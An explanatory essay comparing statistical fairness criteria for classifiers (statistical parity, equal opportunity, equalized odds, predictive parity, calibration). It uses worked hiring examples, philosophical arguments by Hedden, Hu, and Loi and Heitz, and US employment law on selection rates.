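Some researchers defend statistical parity because the labels may be biased. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes the recorded label from the construct, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only whom the police caught. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same crime, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups.

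Yeom and Tschantz say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap in its selection rates is larger than the gap in the construct. If the groups do not differ in the construct, any gap in selection rates amplifies disparity, so the model has to satisfy statistical parity. If the labels are accurate, the base rates of 0.50 and 0.20 in the hiring example justify a gap of up to 0.30. Yeom and Tschantz consider both extremes unlikely in practice and define a range of views between them. For example, an employer who thinks that only half of the recorded difference is real should allow a gap of at most 0.15, which is the example classifier's gap.

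A second reason to use statistical parity, given in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, is that even accurate labels can record an unjust situation. If neither reason applies, the metric may be of little use for judging fairness.

When base rates differ, statistical parity rules out a perfect classifier. This is a strong objection if the labels are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that predicts physical strength, which could become useless if it had to select men and women at the same rate. The objection is weaker if the labels are biased, because a "perfect" classifier then only reproduces the bias.

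Another objection to statistical parity is that an employer can satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. The employer studies the applications from group 0 and selects 250 qualified people, then picks 250 people at random from group 1, of whom about 125 are qualified. The selection rates are equal, but the people hired from group 1 will perform worse, which gives the group a bad track record.

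Equal opportunity detects this, because the true positive rates are 0.50 and 0.25. But the employer can satisfy equal opportunity just as carelessly by picking 500 people at random from group 1. About 250 of them are qualified, so both true positive rates are 0.50. Equalized odds rules this out too, because the false positive rates are 0 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1.

Supporters of statistical parity also have to decide at what level to measure it, because a gap in the overall rates can disappear or reverse within subgroups (Simpson's paradox). In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley were more likely to get in than women, yet only four of 85 departments showed bias against women. Whether the overall gap was unfair depends partly on why women and men applied to different departments, which the selection rates do not show.

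### Equal opportunity and trusted labels

The case for equal opportunity is that qualified people deserve the same chance whatever their group, and that a perfect classifier satisfies it. That case depends on the records correctly identifying who is qualified. Suppose 400 people in group 1 are qualified, but past managers recognised only 200 of them. A classifier trained on the managers' records selects 100 of those 200 and nobody else from the group. The recorded true positive rate is 0.50, but the real one is 100/400, or 0.25. The metric is proper because the data fix its denominator, but here they fix it at 200 instead of 400.

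With accurate labels, equalized odds prevents a model from amplifying disparity. A group's selection rate is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times (true positive rate − false positive rate), so the selection rate gap cannot exceed the base rate gap.

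Equal opportunity alone can allow a larger gap in selection rates than in base rates. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.60 in both groups of the hiring example, but the false positive rate is 0.60 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. The selection rates are then 0.60 and 0.12, a gap of 0.48, although the base rates differ by only 0.30. Fairlearn's documentation recommends equal opportunity where extra false positives do much less harm than false negatives.

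Equal opportunity can also conflict with applying the same standard to everyone. In the earlier worked example, a single cut-off gave group 0 a higher true positive rate because that group had more clearly qualified people. Equalising the rates therefore required a different cut-off for each group.

The statistician Sharad Goel, in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, argued that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For example, a bank that lowers its cut-off for one group will lend to more people in that group who default. Even when a metric suits the situation, the method used to satisfy it may be objectionable. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats group-specific cut-offs and random decisions as separate moral questions.

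### Predictive parity and unequal selection

The usual argument for predictive parity is that a positive prediction should be equally strong evidence in every group. Yeom and Tschantz object that predictive parity doesn't limit how far a model can amplify disparity, even if the share of qualified people among those rejected must also be the same in every group.

In the hiring example, suppose that in both groups 51% of the people selected and 19% of those rejected are qualified. Under the sufficiency formula, the employer must then select about 97% of group 0 and 3% of group 1, a gap of 0.94 in selection rates for a gap of 0.30 in base rates. Predictive parity can also lead an employer to reject the most qualified people in a group, as shown earlier.

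Calibrated scores can still lead to large gaps in selection rates between groups, because a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. If everyone in one group has a 52% chance of being qualified and everyone in the other has a 48% chance, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 are calibrated within each group. But a cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

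### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that none of these metrics is necessary for a fair prediction, except possibly calibration within groups. In his example, each person gets a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method uses the chance on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, so it cannot be unfair to anyone because of their room.

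Suppose the people end up in the rooms like this, and the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| Room | Chance on the label | People | Prediction | Coins that land heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 10 | Heads | 6 |
| B | 0.40 | 10 | Tails | 4 |

Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. The other rates all differ:

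| Rate | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

This method violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, all but calibration within groups. The impossibility theorems cannot explain the violations, because they apply only when base rates differ, and here the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because room A contains clearer cases, with chances further from 0.5.

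Enforcing statistical parity here would make the predictions worse. The way that adds the fewest expected mistakes is to predict heads for two people in room B whose coins have a 0.40 chance of landing heads. This raises the expected number of mistakes from 12 to 12.4 and treats those two people differently from the others with the same label.

Methods for proper metrics can impose statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but Hedden rejects all three as requirements. These methods cannot impose calibration within groups, because it is not a limit on a gap with fixed denominators. An employer who accepts Hedden's argument would instead train with a proper scoring rule and recalibrate the scores where necessary.

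One counterexample can show that a criterion is not always necessary, but not that violating it is harmless. Hedden accepts that violations may be evidence of unfairness. He also notes that room membership carries no history of oppression and does not influence the coins, whereas race and gender affect people's lives and the features a model uses. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar risk distributions than the two rooms do.

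Hedden's coin argument also concerns predictions more than decisions. He allows that a society might use fair predictions but set different cut-offs for different groups to reduce an injustice. He compares this to dealing with traffic and inequality separately, by charging drivers to enter a congested city and cutting income tax for lower earners. Someone could therefore accept the coin argument and still want statistical parity in hiring.

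### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. Hu replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that calibration within groups does not ensure that a score means the same thing for each person, because everyone belongs to many groups.

In Hu's example, everyone in eight groups of equal size has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows the share of each group that actually has the outcome.

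| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and age, since the average is 80% for black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women, so the score is not calibrated by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has an 80% chance if we treat her as a white person or a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the "reference class problem".

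Multicalibration would correct the errors in this table, but one could divide Emily's group again using other facts about her. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because one can always define a group of the people that any other predictor gets wrong. Hu also argues that a statistical criterion cannot establish that someone got a bad score because of their race, since that person also belongs to other groups with different error patterns.

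Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration has a special status, but Hu extends the same criticism to other group criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about fairness to individuals. Calibration can still be useful for finding errors. If a score is too high for women on average, correcting it is an improvement even if the new score is not exactly right for each woman.

### When miscalibration harms a group

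Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They treat a practice as discriminatory only if, among other conditions, it makes members of a socially important group worse off than others.

In the first case, a recommendation system gives Ann and Bob scores for films, which they read as the chance of enjoying each one. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of enjoying the film, so the best rule is to watch when p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are accurate, so if films are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, she gains an average of 0.25 per film, including the ones she skips.

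If Bob's scores are all 0.2 too high, he watches every film with p above 0.3 and gains only 0.21 on average. If the system makes the same error for all men, it leaves them worse off than women, which Loi and Heitz call discrimination. Errors that never move a score across 0.5 would do no harm in this example, but they would matter to people who need a higher cut-off because they have better things to do than watch a film.

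Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but if p is near 0.1 for the men's films and near 0.4 for the women's, the loss per film is about 0.8 for the men and 0.2 for the women.

In the second case, a judge uses high-risk or low-risk labels to decide whether to release prisoners. The labels have equal error rates for men and women but different predictive values, because men and women reoffend at different rates. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same expected harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the lack of calibration is not discriminatory.

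This conclusion depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. Suppose they make up 80% of the women and 60% of the men, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of them in prison in each group. The average harm per prisoner is then 0.16 for women and 0.12 for men. Preferring the first comparison means deciding that only people who would not reoffend have a claim to release, which is also the assumption behind equal opportunity.

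### Selection rates in US law

Of these metrics, US employment law mainly uses selection rates. They are practical because calculating them doesn't require knowing who was qualified, which is hard to establish for rejected applicants. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a test for adverse impact. In the hiring example, even a perfect classifier would fail it, because its selection rates of 0.20 and 0.50 have a ratio of 0.40.

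Even when an employer fails the four-fifths rule, the plaintiff still has to link the gap to a particular practice, and the employer can defend that practice by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity. An employer using a perfect classifier would have a strong defence. Machine learning papers often use the rule as a general test of fairness, without these further steps. Fairlearn's developers call this a misuse and say that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law.

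New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. As in statistical parity, the denominator of each rate is the number of people in the group, which does not depend on the tool's output. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum ratio.

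Correcting a gap in selection rates can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters after black and Hispanic candidates disproportionately failed the required tests. The department had wanted to avoid a lawsuit over disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral rule that disadvantages one group.

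On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact cases and to remove the theory from their regulations. The order did not change statutes or court decisions. Job applicants can therefore still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and use selection rates as evidence, but they can no longer expect federal agencies to bring such cases for them.
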